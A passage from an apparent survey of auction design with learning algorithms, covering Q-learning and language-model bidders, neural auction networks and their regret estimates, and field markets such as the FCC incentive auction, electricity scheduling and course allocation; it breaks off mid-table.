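Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about the two formats. They simulated pairs of bidders that use Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the present and future profit from each possible bid. The algorithm usually makes the bid with the highest estimate and occasionally tries a random one. Both bidders valued the item at 1 and could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05.

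Across 1,000 runs of a million auctions each, average revenue per auction was 0.95 in the second-price format and 0.24 in the first-price format. Standard theory predicts no difference, because in a single auction of either kind both bidders should bid 0.95.

Suppose both agents bid 0.3 in a first-price auction, and one of them discovers that 0.35 wins every time. The other starts losing, experiments, and may also arrive at 0.35. Each then wins half the time, as before, but pays more. Their estimates of the profit from bidding 0.35 fall, and both return to 0.3, for which their estimates are still higher. In a second-price auction, an agent that outbids its rival doesn't pay its own bid, so it has no reason to lower it, and bids rise to the maximum.

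Truthfulness was not the main cause of the difference. Banchio and Skrzypacz also simulated auctions in which the winner pays a weighted average of the two bids. When nearly all the weight was on the losing bid, the agents always reached 0.95, even though these auctions aren't truthful. When the simulation nudged agents to try lower bids, they tended to settle below 0.95 even in the second-price auction.

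The first-price results depended on several settings.

| Change to the first-price simulation | Result |
|---|---|
| Agents learn the lowest winning bid and update their estimates for all bids | Bids rise to about 0.9 |
| A third bidder joins | Low bids become less common, but return if agents put more weight on future profits |
| The seller sets a minimum bid of 0.2 | Bids shift upwards |
| Agents try only neighbouring bids | Bids stay low |
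| Agents never stop experimenting | Bids stay low |

The first row largely reconciles the two papers on first-price auctions. Multiplicative weights also updates every bid after every auction, so an agent can learn that its old, lower bid would now lose. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* likewise links the low first-price revenue to specific implementations of symmetric Q-learning agents.

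In second-price auctions, the difference probably comes from the bidders' values. When both agents value the item at 1, an agent that keeps losing is missing a profit it could earn by bidding more. When one agent values it at only 0.5 and the other always bids above that, the loser cannot profit from any bid.

Early experience also affects whether learners come to bid honestly. Kolumbus and Nisan cite work in which learning agents in second-price auctions did so after a long initial phase of random bids. When rivals bid randomly, each agent has a chance to win at many different prices, so it learns that bidding below its value loses profitable auctions. A truthful rule makes the honest bid at least as good as any other, but learners move towards it only if they keep meeting situations in which it is strictly better.

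### Language models as bidders

A language model can bid in an auction it has never played, since it can read the rules and reason about them. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested five models in auctions with three bidders, with all three bidders in each auction running the same model. Each bidder received a random value of up to $49 and was told to maximise its expected profit. The table gives the average distance from the theoretically correct bid, as a percentage of the average correct bid. The human figures are reconstructed from published experiments.

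| Bidder | Second-price auction | First-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 5.7% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 8.7% | 27.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7% | 24.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.9% | 38.2% |

Four of the five models missed the honest bid in the second-price auction by a clear margin, and not all of them erred in the same direction as people. About 92% of people's untruthful bids were too high, whereas 81% of GPT-4o's were too low. GPT-5-mini, the only model that reasons at length before answering, bid almost exactly the honest amount.

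To study why models underbid, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B write a short plan before each bid. The most common plan was to bid just below the item's value to keep a profit margin. This makes sense in a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, but is pointless in a second-price auction, where they pay the second-highest bid. GPT-4o stated this kind of plan in 66% of its first-price plans and 68% of its second-price plans, so it apparently used the same strategy under both rules.

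Such mistakes can cost little. GPT-4o bid $3.30 below its value on average. For a bidder with a value of $34 and two honest rivals, underbidding by that much lowers expected profit by about 14 cents, from $5.46 to $5.32. A bidder would need many auctions to notice the difference, since its profit in each could range from zero to $34. Shah and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they showed bidders the results of earlier sealed-bid auctions.

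Changing how the models bid helped much more. In an ascending clock auction, the price rises step by step and each bidder decides whether to stay in or leave. The last remaining bidder wins and pays the price at which its final rival dropped out, so the outcome is the same as in a second-price auction. But a bidder only has to compare the current price with its value.

| Model | Average bid relative to value, sealed bids | Average bid relative to value, clock |
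|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |

With sealed bids, the wording of the prompt made a large difference. The average absolute error across the four models was $3.20. It fell to $1.95 when Zhu and colleagues added a short explanation that a bid determines whether the bidder wins, not what it pays. It rose to $4.71 when they told the models to be risk-averse, although honest bidding is equally safe for cautious and bold bidders. Inviting the models to think about their opponents' bids also made them less honest. What bidders know about their own values may matter too. In *InfoBid* (2025), models estimated their values from what the seller disclosed. They bid exactly those estimates under full information but sometimes deviated from them under other disclosure rules.

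Under the standard description of the auction, the more capable models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) missed the honest bid by an average of $0.03. Zhu and colleagues then reworded the same rule to tell bidders that the others' bids set a "price to win". The two GPT-5 models still bid honestly, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from $0.12 to $2.24 and Claude Sonnet 5's from zero to $8.70. In many of its plans, Claude Sonnet 5 worked out the correct strategy for a first-price auction and used it in this second-price one.

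## Experiments on auctions learned by neural networks

In 1981, Myerson worked out which truthful auction earns the most revenue from a single item, but nobody knows the answer for several items, even with just two bidders and two different items. Since 2019, computer scientists have trained neural networks to find good auctions instead. A trained network usually isn't exactly truthful, so its designers have to estimate how much bidders could gain by lying. They use another approximate optimisation to do this, and the resulting estimate can be badly wrong.

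### How RegretNet learns an auction

Paul Dütting and colleagues introduced RegretNet, the first of these systems, in 2019. *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues, 2022) describes it as two neural networks that both take every bidder's bid for every item as input. A bidder's value for a package is the sum of its values for the items.

The allocation network outputs the probability that each bidder receives each item, and the probability that the item stays unsold. The payment network outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder, who pays that fraction of its reported value for what it expects to receive. For example, if a bidder bids 0.8 for an item, has a 50% chance of getting it and is assigned a fraction of 0.6, it pays 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. An honest bidder therefore never pays more than the value it expects to receive.

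This structure doesn't stop bidders from gaining by lying. Training discourages such gains by penalising misreport regret, the most a bidder could have gained by lying when the others' bids stay fixed. It draws simulated bidders from a known distribution and repeats two steps:

1. For each bidder, start from a random lie and improve it by gradient ascent, a series of small changes that each aim to raise the bidder's profit.
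2. Adjust both networks to reduce the following quantity, added up over all bidders:

−payment + λ × regret + (ρ/2) × regret².

Here "regret" is the gain from the best lie found in the first step. The weight λ rises while any regret remains, and ρ rises on a fixed schedule, so the same amount of regret is penalised more heavily over time.

The early results looked very good. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reran RegretNet with its original search settings, on bidders whose values for each item were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The last column below gives the revenue from selling each item separately in a second-price auction with a minimum bid of 0.5.

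| Bidders | Items | RegretNet's revenue | Average regret (thousandths) | Revenue from separate auctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.553 | 0.23 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.878 | 0.26 | 0.833 |
| 3 | 10 | 5.54 | 1.62 | 5.31 |
| 5 | 10 | 6.76 | 4.72 | 6.72 |

With three bidders and ten items, RegretNet earned 4% more than separate auctions for each item. A search for profitable lies found that a bidder could gain only about 0.0016 on average by lying, compared with an average payment of 1.85 per bidder.

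RegretNet had several successors. ALGnet trains a second network to produce the lies, and CITransNet also takes descriptions of the bidders and items as input. Ivanov and colleagues proposed RegretFormer, which relates the bids to one another using attention layers, the building blocks of language models. Their method also lets the designer set a regret budget as a share of revenue, such as 0.1%. Training strengthens the penalty when measured regret is over the budget and weakens it when regret is under. The budget starts loose because a tight one early in training can trap the network in an auction with no regret and little revenue. Ivanov and colleagues reported that RegretFormer consistently produced more revenue than RegretNet on the same budget.

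### What a stronger search for lies found

Each of these papers measured regret with its own search settings. You and colleagues compared them.

| Network | Starting lies | Steps from each | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.1 |
| ALGnet | 300 | 300 | 0.001 |
| RegretFormer | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| CITransNet | 100 | 200 | 0.001 |

The settings of gradient ascent matter because a bidder's profit can have many peaks as its false bid varies. Gradient ascent climbs a nearby peak, which may be a low one. It can also run out of steps before it reaches the top, or take steps so large that it jumps over the peak.

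You et al. then tested three of the networks with one another's settings, in auctions with three bidders and ten items. The table gives average regret in thousandths.

| Search used | Regret found in RegretNet | Regret found in ALGnet | Regret found in RegretFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet's | 1.62 | 4.78 | 10.59 |
| ALGnet's | 0.40 | 1.56 | 144.02 |
| RegretFormer's | 1.55 | 3.89 | 5.17 |

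A search for profitable lies can work well on one network and poorly on another. RegretFormer's regret was 5.17 thousandths under its own search and 144.02 under ALGnet's, nearly 28 times as much. ALGnet's much smaller steps probably made the difference. More computing doesn't explain it, because RegretNet's search used more starting lies and more steps than ALGnet's but found only 10.59 thousandths on RegretFormer. On RegretNet itself, however, ALGnet's search found only a quarter of the regret that RegretNet's own search did.

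A larger search for profitable lies found more regret in ALGnet. With five bidders and ten items, a search with 300 starting lies and 100 steps took 3 hours and gave a regret estimate of 0.00015. A search with 1,000 starting lies and 2,000 steps took 217 hours and gave an estimate of 0.00524.

Checking every possible lie is out of the question in auctions of this size. If each bid can take 1,000 levels, a bidder in a ten-item auction has 10³⁰ possible reports. You and colleagues therefore first considered only lies about a single item, of which there are about 10,000. A bidder who may lie about all its values may also lie about just one, so

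regret ≥ the largest gain from lying about a single item.

This lower bound shows that some published search settings are too weak. With three bidders and ten items, ALGnet's own search missed profitable lies about single items and estimated a regret of 1.56 thousandths, below the bound of 2.17 thousandths.

The lower bound can be far below the true regret when the best lie changes several bids at once. Adding up the gains from the best lie about each item gives another quick estimate of regret, but it can be too high or too low. For ALGnet with two bidders and two items, where an exhaustive search is possible, the lower bound was 0.59 thousandths, the true regret 0.72 and the sum 0.77.

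You and colleagues therefore used the single-item lies as starting points for gradient ascent. One starting point combined the best lies about all the items, and each of the others changed the bid for only one item. In the five-bidder auction, this search found a regret of 5.25 thousandths in 1.2 hours, matching the estimate that had taken 217 hours. For RegretFormer, they added 240 randomised starting points.

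| Network | Bidders | Items | Regret under its own search (thousandths) | Regret under the new search (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 3 | 10 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| RegretNet | 5 | 10 | 4.72 | 5.25 |
| ALGnet | 3 | 10 | 1.56 | 4.73 |
| CITransNet | 3 | 10 | 0.24 | 4.82 |
| RegretFormer | 2 | 2 | 0.59 | 21.65 |
| RegretFormer | 3 | 10 | 5.17 | 365.80 |

RegretNet's original regret estimate held up well, but RegretFormer's regret with three bidders was 71 times its original estimate. The ten items together are worth at most 7.5 on average, and RegretFormer's revenue was 6.18, so honest bidders would make a profit of at most 0.44 each. You et al. define regret per bidder, so RegretFormer's regret of 0.366 means that lying could raise a bidder's profit by more than 80%. The revenue of 6.18 assumes that bidders bid honestly anyway.

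A stricter regret budget hardly helped. In the auction with two bidders and two items, cutting RegretFormer's budget to a tenth reduced the regret found by its own search from 0.59 to 0.04 thousandths, but the regret found by the new search fell only from 21.65 to 18.31 thousandths. This is probably because training penalises only the lies that its own search finds. A network can therefore avoid the penalty by making profitable lies hard to find, which may reduce revenue less than making them unprofitable.

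A weak search for profitable lies makes a mechanism look more truthful than it is. Finding such a lie proves that regret is at least as large as the gain from it, but failing to find one puts no upper limit on regret. RegretFormer's regret is therefore at least 365.80, and RegretNet's could be higher than 1.62, the most anyone has found so far. Ivanov and colleagues had tried to guard against this by testing each network with lies found for another, but that check also depends on the search finding good lies.

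The new search took 0.27 hours to test ALGnet on 10,000 auctions with three bidders, or about a tenth of a second per auction. A bidder with a copy of the network and a good guess of its rivals' bids could therefore quickly find a lie that was hard for researchers to find.

### Large gains on rare bids

Even a correct average can hide large gains in individual auctions. In *Towards Prior-Free Approximately Truthful One-Shot Auction Learning via Differential Privacy*, Reusche and Della Penna (2021) train RegretNet on a single set of bids and use differential privacy to limit each bidder's influence. They define expected regret in the standard way, as an average over sets of bids drawn from the distribution of bidders' values. An average regret of 0.001 could mean that a bidder can gain 0.001 in every auction, or 1 in one auction out of 1,000.

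Average regret limits how often large gains can occur. If average regret is a, regret can reach r in at most a fraction a/r of auctions. For RegretNet with three bidders and ten items, an average of 0.00162 would mean a bidder could gain 0.1 or more in at most 1.62% of auctions. But these could all be auctions in which the bidder has an unusual combination of values. A bidder with those values would then gain from lying almost every time. The average also doesn't apply if real bidders' values follow a different distribution from the simulated ones.

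Researchers estimate the average from a sample, which adds some uncertainty. Suppose regret is always between 0 and B, and a researcher tests N auctions that played no part in training. By a standard inequality, the researcher can be 95% confident that

true average ≤ sample average + B × √(ln 20 / 2N).

With ten items worth up to 1 each, B is 10. For 10,000 auctions the last term is then 0.122, about 75 times RegretNet's estimated regret. Reducing the term to 0.001 would take about 150 million auctions. This formula allows for the most extreme patterns of regret, and methods that use the variation in the sample can often give a tighter bound. If no bidder could have gained more than 0.1 in any of 10,000 sampled auctions, the researcher can also be 95% confident that gains that large are possible in fewer than 0.03% of all auctions.

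These bounds cover only the error from testing a limited number of auctions. They assume that the researcher knows the exact regret in each one. If the search misses the bidders' most profitable lies, the regret estimate will be too low, and testing more auctions will not correct it.

### Networks that are truthful by construction

One way to avoid measuring regret is to train only networks that give bidders no reason to lie, whatever the networks' parameters. Training errors can then reduce revenue, but bidding truthfully remains optimal.

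RochetNet learns a menu of options and prices for a single buyer. The buyer receives the option that is best for the values it reports, so it can't gain by lying. For two items with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, theorists have proved that the best menu offers either item for about 0.67 or both for about 0.86, and earns 0.549 on average. In the same setting, RegretFormer earned 0.575 with a regret of 0.00171. No truthful mechanism can earn that much, so part of RegretFormer's revenue depends on buyers reporting honestly even when they would gain by lying.

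Ravindranath, Jiang and Parkes (2026), in *Data Market Design through Deep Learning*, extend RochetNet to the sale of information. The seller recommends an action to each buyer, who can lie about its beliefs, ignore the recommendation, or do both. With one buyer, their menu makes all of these unprofitable. With several buyers, they use RegretNet's approach, which is only approximately truthful. But they also used the trained networks to conjecture an optimal design for several buyers, which they then proved optimal. The proof doesn't depend on how accurately the networks were trained.

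Affine maximisers choose the outcome with the highest weighted sum of reported values plus a fixed bonus for that outcome, and training sets the weights and bonuses. Because they optimise exactly over a fixed set of outcomes, a weighted version of the VCG payments makes them truthful with any number of bidders. For example, if one bidder wants one item and keeping the item has a bonus of 0.5, the seller sells only when the bid is above 0.5, and charges 0.5. Ivanov and colleagues point out that restricted families of auctions like this one may not include the auction with the highest revenue. The set of outcomes also has to be small enough to search exactly.

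GemNet instead extends RochetNet's menus to several bidders by giving each one a menu that depends on the others' bids. Two bidders may then choose the same item. According to *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, 2026), GemNet prevents this by adjusting the payment network after training. It makes the adjustment on a grid of possible bids, and covers the bids in between by using a limit on how fast the network's output can change. With ten levels per bid, such a grid has 10,000 combinations for two bidders and two items, and 10³⁰ for three bidders and ten items.

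For a single item, a designer can build monotonicity into the network, but this can reduce revenue. Guo and colleagues studied networks that give each bidder a priority score and sell to the bidder with the highest score. A bidder's score can only rise with their own bid, and it can't rise when others bid more. A higher rival bid therefore never lowers the price a bidder has to pay.

Suppose a second bidder's value is always close to zero but reveals what the first bidder will pay. Half the time, the second bidder bids exactly zero and the first values the item at 1. Otherwise, the second bids slightly more than zero and the first values the item at 0.5. A truthful auction can charge the first bidder 1 when the second bid is zero and 0.5 when it is higher, for an average revenue of 0.75. The priority-score networks can't lower the first bidder's price when the second bid is higher, so they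 earn at most about 0.5.

In tests with five bidders, two networks of this kind earned 18% and 19% less than an upper limit on revenue. Guo and colleagues' training method reduced these shortfalls to about 3%, but a second-price auction with a well-chosen minimum bid had a shortfall of only 2.4%.

### Verifying a trained network

Guo and colleagues prefer to train an unrestricted network and then check whether it is truthful. They study single-item auctions in which bidders' values are correlated. Each bidder has only one private value, so threshold prices make any monotone network truthful.

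The test for monotonicity uses mixed-integer programming, an exact method for solving optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. The solver searches for a bidder who wins with one bid but loses with a higher one while the other bids stay the same. The network's calculations consist of linear formulas and simple on-off switches, so the solver can represent them exactly. If it proves that no such case exists, the network is monotone for all possible bids, including rare ones. Gradient ascent cannot prove this because it can miss violations that exist.

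The network learns to imitate a rule that always sells to the bidder who adds the most expected revenue. This rule usually isn't monotone, but the violations tend to be small. The network has only two layers of 20 units, too few to reproduce these violations, so the rule it learns is often monotone. In the randomly generated cases with up to five bidders, at least six out of ten training runs passed the monotonicity test.

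If a network fails, Guo and colleagues can start again or train it further on the violations the solver found. As a last resort, they repair it while the auction is running. The solver finds the highest bid at which the winner would still have lost, and the winner's price becomes at least that high. In the ten-unit example from earlier, where a bug made the program ignore B's bids between 9.6 and 9.8, this repair would let B win only above 9.8. The auction would be truthful, but the seller would lose any sale to B at a lower price.

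The table shows how far average revenue fell short of the upper limit, which a truthful auction may be unable to reach. Guo and colleagues also applied their verification to a version of RegretNet.

| Bidders | Guo and colleagues' network | Verified RegretNet | Second-price auction with the best minimum bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26% | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 0.36% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.87% | 2.8% | 2.4% |

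With five bidders, the verified RegretNet earned less revenue than the second-price auction. This result may not hold for RegretNet in general, because Guo and colleagues used it mainly as a baseline and did little to tune it. But it shows why the revenue of an approximately truthful auction isn't comparable to that of an exactly truthful one.

Guo and colleagues also constructed distributions meant to defeat their method. On the hardest of these, the best network that was monotone without help fell 3.4% short of the upper limit. Combining extra training on violations with the repair reduced the shortfall to 1%.

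Verification takes a lot of computing even for small networks. Checking the five-bidder versions of RegretNet, which had two layers of 50 units, took between 21 and 100 minutes each. The seller doesn't have to check a network again once it has passed, but the repair requires the solver in every auction. Simulating 10,000 auctions with the repair took up to six hours.

The method covers auctions of a single item, or of identical units when each bidder wants only one. It doesn't cover the ten-item auctions in which RegretFormer failed. A bidder there can change ten bids at once, so checking that a winner who raises its bid still wins no longer proves that the auction is truthful. A solver would have to search every combination of false bids, using much larger networks.

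### Looking inside a trained auction

*Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines what a trained network, CITransNet, computes internally, mainly in auctions with two bidders and five items. One of the network's layers produces 64 numbers for each bidder and item. Kong and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs these numbers from at most 32 features in a list of 512. Replacing the original numbers with this reconstruction barely changed the auction's allocations and payments.

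A language model then wrote a short explanation of each feature, such as "activates when the bidder wins valuable items at a low price". To test the explanations, a separate run of the model used them to predict which new auctions would activate each feature. The explanations were informative but far from reliable. With equal numbers of active and inactive cases, 63% of the model's "active" predictions were correct, compared with about 50% when the explanations were shuffled.

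Kong and colleagues also switched off, halved and doubled each feature, and measured the effect on outcomes such as revenue or a bidder's profit. For 165 of the 512 features, the chosen outcome moved steadily in the predicted direction. Some of these features also affected the incentive to lie. Strengthening them one at a time significantly raised the estimated regret for 26 features and lowered it for 17. Doubling one feature linked to bidders' profits raised estimated regret by 0.033.

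In a simpler single-item auction, one of the network's features distinguished well between cases where Myerson's optimal auction would and wouldn't sell the item. Strengthening this feature moved the network's allocations and payments slightly closer to Myerson's. The network had therefore learned something similar to a minimum price, although nobody had given it the optimal auction to copy.

These results don't prove that the auction is truthful, because the regret estimates are only lower bounds, as Kong and colleagues acknowledge. They estimated regret by gradient ascent from 20 starting lies, with 200 steps each, and repeated the search three times. These settings are similar to CITransNet's own, and You and colleagues found that a search with CITransNet's settings missed most of the regret. A change that lowers the estimate may therefore have made lies less profitable, or it may only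 have made them harder for the search to find.

The paper presents the audit as a complement to formal certification. The audit can help a designer work out which part of a network to change, and the designer can then measure regret again with a stronger search. It can't rule out a profitable lie, because such a lie might depend on any of the 347 features that didn't pass the tests.

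## Field records from markets run on approximate solvers

Large markets for radio spectrum, electricity and university courses run on software that can't always find the best outcome. The records of these markets don't include what participants truly value, so researchers learn most by rerunning the software on recorded or estimated inputs. Much of the evidence therefore mixes field data with simulation.

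### The United States broadcast incentive auction

Between March 2016 and April 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, paid some television stations $10.05bn for their broadcast rights and sold mobile phone companies licences to use the freed frequencies for $19.8bn. The remaining stations had to fit into fewer channels. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains that a station on channel 51 might be moved to channel 41.

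Determining whether a given set of stations fits in the available channels is hard because nearby stations can't share a channel, and some can't use adjacent ones. Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and Segal (2017), in *Economics and computer science of a radio spectrum reallocation*, count 2.7 million such restrictions among 2,993 American and Canadian stations. The three, who advised the FCC on the auction, could not find the most valuable set of stations to keep on the air even with weeks of computing.

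Approximation error ruled out VCG payments in the radio spectrum reallocation. In *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation*, Milgrom and Segal (2020) calculate that with 2,000 stations, a 1% error in one of the two totals used to compute a VCG price would change that price by 20 times the value of an average station.

The FCC used a descending clock auction instead, which worked roughly as follows:

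1. Each station received a high opening offer. Stations with more viewers or more potential for interference received higher offers.
2. In each round, the software took the stations one at a time and checked whether the station could fit alongside those that had already left the auction.
3. If it could, the auction lowered its price. The station then either accepted the lower price or left for good and kept broadcasting.
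4. If it couldn't, its price froze, and it stood to sell at the last price it had accepted.

The auction needed about 75,000 of these checks, and the FCC allowed one minute for each. The advisers built a custom program, SATFC, and tuned it on problems from simulated auctions. In tests it solved over 96% of problems within a minute, compared with roughly 80% for the best existing solver of the same type. When SATFC ran out of time, the auction treated the station as if it didn't fit and froze its price.

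A timeout never gives the owner of a single station a reason to lie. Suppose a station is worth $5m to its owner, who has already accepted $6m. If the checker times out, the owner sells for $6m and gains $1m. If the check succeeds, the price might fall to $5.5m, which the owner can accept or refuse. The owner can't cause a timeout by bidding differently, because the check depends only on which other stations have left the auction, and the software doesn't process the owner's bid until the check is complete.

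If the owner leaves while the price is above $5m, it gives up a possible profit, and if it stays once the price falls below $5m, it risks selling at a loss. Milgrom and Segal prove that honest bidding is therefore "obviously" best, meaning that the worst result of bidding honestly is at least as good as the best result of departing from it. The owner needs to know only that the price never rises and that leaving is possible at every price cut. Each seller in effect receives a threshold price calculated for the allocation rule that the imperfect checker actually carries out.

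A timeout costs the buyer money only if the station would have fitted. In that case the auction either buys a station it didn't need or pays too much for one, as *Assessing Economic Outcomes in Simulated Reverse Clock Auctions for Radio Spectrum* (2017) explains. Leyton-Brown and colleagues expected most timeouts to involve stations that wouldn't have fitted, because SATFC is faster at finding an arrangement than at proving that none exists.

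The designers estimated the losses by simulating auctions with 202 stations in and around New York, few enough that they could compute the exact optimum. The stations the clock auction bought were worth on average 5% more in total than the cheapest set that would have cleared the same channels, and 10% more in the worst of five simulations. The auction also paid 14% to 30% less than VCG would have.

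These results depended on a good checker. A simple checker that never moved a station it had already placed raised payments by 44% to 91% in the regional simulations and by 228% to 299% in national ones. *Artificial Intelligence and Market Design* (Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and colleagues, 2024) later reported that even the best off-the-shelf checker could have raised both payments and the value lost by more than 20%. All these estimates assume that stations bid honestly.

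Timeouts also mean that the result of Akbarpour and colleagues on investment, which assumes a perfect checker, may not hold for the actual auction.

### Where honest bidding could fail anyway

The actual auction was more complicated than the version covered by the proof, because a station could also offer to move to VHF, a less desirable frequency band, for a smaller payment. According to the 2024 study, this option meant that honest bidding was no longer obviously best. Only 52% of bids to move to the lower part of that band succeeded, and 13% of bids to move to the upper part. Some stations might have done better by asking to move before moving became their preferred option.

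Owners of several stations had a clearer reason to hold back. Suppose three neighbouring stations can't share a channel, and two channels remain. The stations are worth $9m, $4m and $3m, and the auction offers all three the same falling price. The first station leaves the auction at $9m and the second at $4m. No channel is left for the third, so it sells for $4m.

Now suppose one company owns both the second and third stations and keeps the second out of the auction, so that it occupies a channel from the start. When the first station leaves at $9m, no channel remains for the third, which sells for $9m. The owner still has the second station and receives $5m more than before.

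This strategy works even with a perfect checker, because the auction treats stations with the same owner as separate bidders. Milgrom and Segal write that the problem grew after the design was largely complete, as investors bought several stations in the same markets. Ulrich Doraszelski and colleagues simulated such strategies and concluded that limiting the participation of jointly owned stations could have reduced the harm.

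The FCC released the bids two years after the auction, but they don't show how much strategic bidding took place. The 2024 study used them to estimate what stations were worth to their owners. An owner who accepts $6m for a station but refuses $5.5m, for example, should value it somewhere between the two. Most of the ranges were much wider than this. The method also assumes that owners bid honestly, so it can't test whether they did. A station that its owner withheld to raise another's price looks the same in the data as one that its owner wanted to keep.

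### Power schedules that are almost optimal

In many regions, a grid operator decides a day ahead which power plants will run in each hour. Plants submit their costs, including start-up costs, and their limits, such as how quickly they can change their output. The operator's software searches for the cheapest schedule that meets expected demand. All plants running in a given hour receive the same price per unit of energy, based on the cost of supplying slightly more.

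This payment rule isn't truthful even with an exact solver, since a large producer may be able to raise the price by exaggerating its costs. An approximate solver adds another problem, because a small error in total cost can shift a much larger profit between owners. Suppose either of two plants could supply the last block of power, one for $10,000 and the other for $10,001, and the block sells for $12,000. Choosing the second plant raises total cost by $1 but moves a profit of about $2,000 from one owner to the other.

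Johnson, Oren and Svoboda (1997) studied this effect in *Equity and efficiency of unit commitment in competitive electricity markets*, using demand data from Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility, and a simplified set of 17 plants. Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren (2008) summarise the study's finding in *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment*, reporting that schedules with nearly the same total cost gave individual plants very different profits. Johnson and colleagues warned that plant owners might therefore misstate their plants' costs or technical limits to influence which schedule the software chose.

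Sioshansi and colleagues repeated the exercise with 276 plants, using real offers submitted to the New England grid operator. The cheapest schedule cost $8.07m for the day. An older method, Lagrangian relaxation, produced eleven schedules that cost between 0.5% and 1.8% more. In each of them, between 109 and 141 plants earned a different profit than under the cheapest schedule. One plant would have lost $18,499 under the cheapest schedule, but its results under the other eleven ranged from a loss of $1,183 to a profit of $4,187. Profits here are calculated from the costs that plants claimed, because their real costs are private.

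Most operators cover such losses with "make-whole" payments, which ensure that a plant recovers its claimed costs over the day. In the simulations, these payments reduced the average change in a plant's profit but not the largest changes, which ranged from about $23,600 to $33,600. A plant that expects a make-whole payment can also gain by exaggerating its costs, as long as the software still schedules it.

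A newer method, branch and bound, finds successively better schedules and can eventually prove that one is optimal. In the simplified New England model, it found five schedules within 0.005% of the optimum before finding the optimal one. The optimal schedule ran two plants that had submitted identical offers, while each of the earlier five ran only one of them. In this model, make-whole payments removed nearly all the resulting differences in profit.

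They didn't do so in a fuller model, which included bids from buyers and more detailed plant costs. The software maximised the total gains from trade in this model, passing through 38 schedules before reaching the optimum of $10.87m. The table compares five of them with the optimum, after make-whole payments.

| Schedule | Shortfall in total gains | Average change in a plant's profit per MWh | Largest change per MWh |
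|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $130,141 | $0.44 | $3.07 |
| 17th | $13,987 | $0.04 | $0.32 |
| 20th | $6,768 | $0.20 | $5.61 |
| 34th | $111 | $0.26 | $1.08 |
| 38th | $0.09 | $0.01 | $0.07 |

The 34th schedule was 0.001% short of the optimum, yet on average it changed plants' profits more than six times as much as the 17th did. Its hourly prices were up to 4.6% too high. Stopping closer to the optimum therefore doesn't necessarily bring each plant closer to its optimal profit.

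These studies hold the plants' offers fixed, so they measure how much a plant could gain or lose from the solver's choice, not whether any plant can influence that choice. To influence it, a plant would have to predict where the solver would stop. The erratic results in the table suggest this is hard on any one day, but a company that submits offers every day has many chances to experiment. Sioshansi and colleagues note that critics of Britain's original electricity pool accused generators of manipulating their offers. Even if the critics were right, the offers alone wouldn't show whether a generator was exploiting its market power, the payment rule or the solver.

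In 2008, PJM, which runs a large grid in the eastern United States, stopped its solver when it reached a time limit or came close enough to the optimum, and used the best schedule found. California and Texas were preparing to adopt the same kind of solver. Plants could instead decide for themselves when to run. According to another paper co-written by O'Neill, this avoids some of the incentive problems but usually raises total costs, because nobody coordinates the plants. Later research proposed calculating prices from a relaxed problem in which a plant can be partly switched on, which limits how much money can shift between plants when the schedule changes slightly.

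### Allocating university courses

Some business and law schools allocate course places with a mechanism called approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. Students report their preferences and receive nearly equal budgets of artificial money, with small random differences to break ties. Software then searches for course prices at which every student can have the best schedule they can afford without overfilling any course.

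The economist Eric Budish proved that an approximate solution always exists, with only a small mismatch between places and demand, but finding one is intractable in the worst case. The mechanism is also strategy-proof in the large, meaning that the gain from lying vanishes as the number of students grows. But Budish, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)*, point out that this guarantee is of little use to real schools because it requires many more students than there are possible preferences. With 50 courses, there are over two million ways to choose five, and far more ways to rank those choices.

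The previous commercial software was too slow to test whether students could gain by lying about their preferences, which requires solving the same allocation problem many times. On one large problem, demand still did not match the available places after four hours. Budish and colleagues wrote a program that removed the mismatch in under a minute. The program repeatedly raises the prices of oversubscribed courses and lowers those of undersubscribed ones, and it adjusts each student's budget by up to about 1% to remove any remaining mismatch.

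Those adjustments depend on what students report, so a student could gain by lying. The program therefore ranked students at random and required that no student prefer the courses of anyone ranked below them to their own. This condition makes the mechanism strategy-proof in the large.

To look for lies that would help a student, Budish and colleagues treated real reports from three business schools as students' true preferences. For each student, a program raised or lowered the reported value of one course at a time and kept any change that helped. It tested each change on only five random draws, so the researchers checked promising lies with at least 100 more runs. They then checked the lies that passed with another 100.

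In two schools, the search found almost nothing. In the third, which had about 500 students, it found the lies listed below. The last row shows a different mechanism, used at Harvard Business School and already known to be open to manipulation.

| Mechanism | Students with a profitable lie | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| New program, no rule about envy | 21 | 13.5% |
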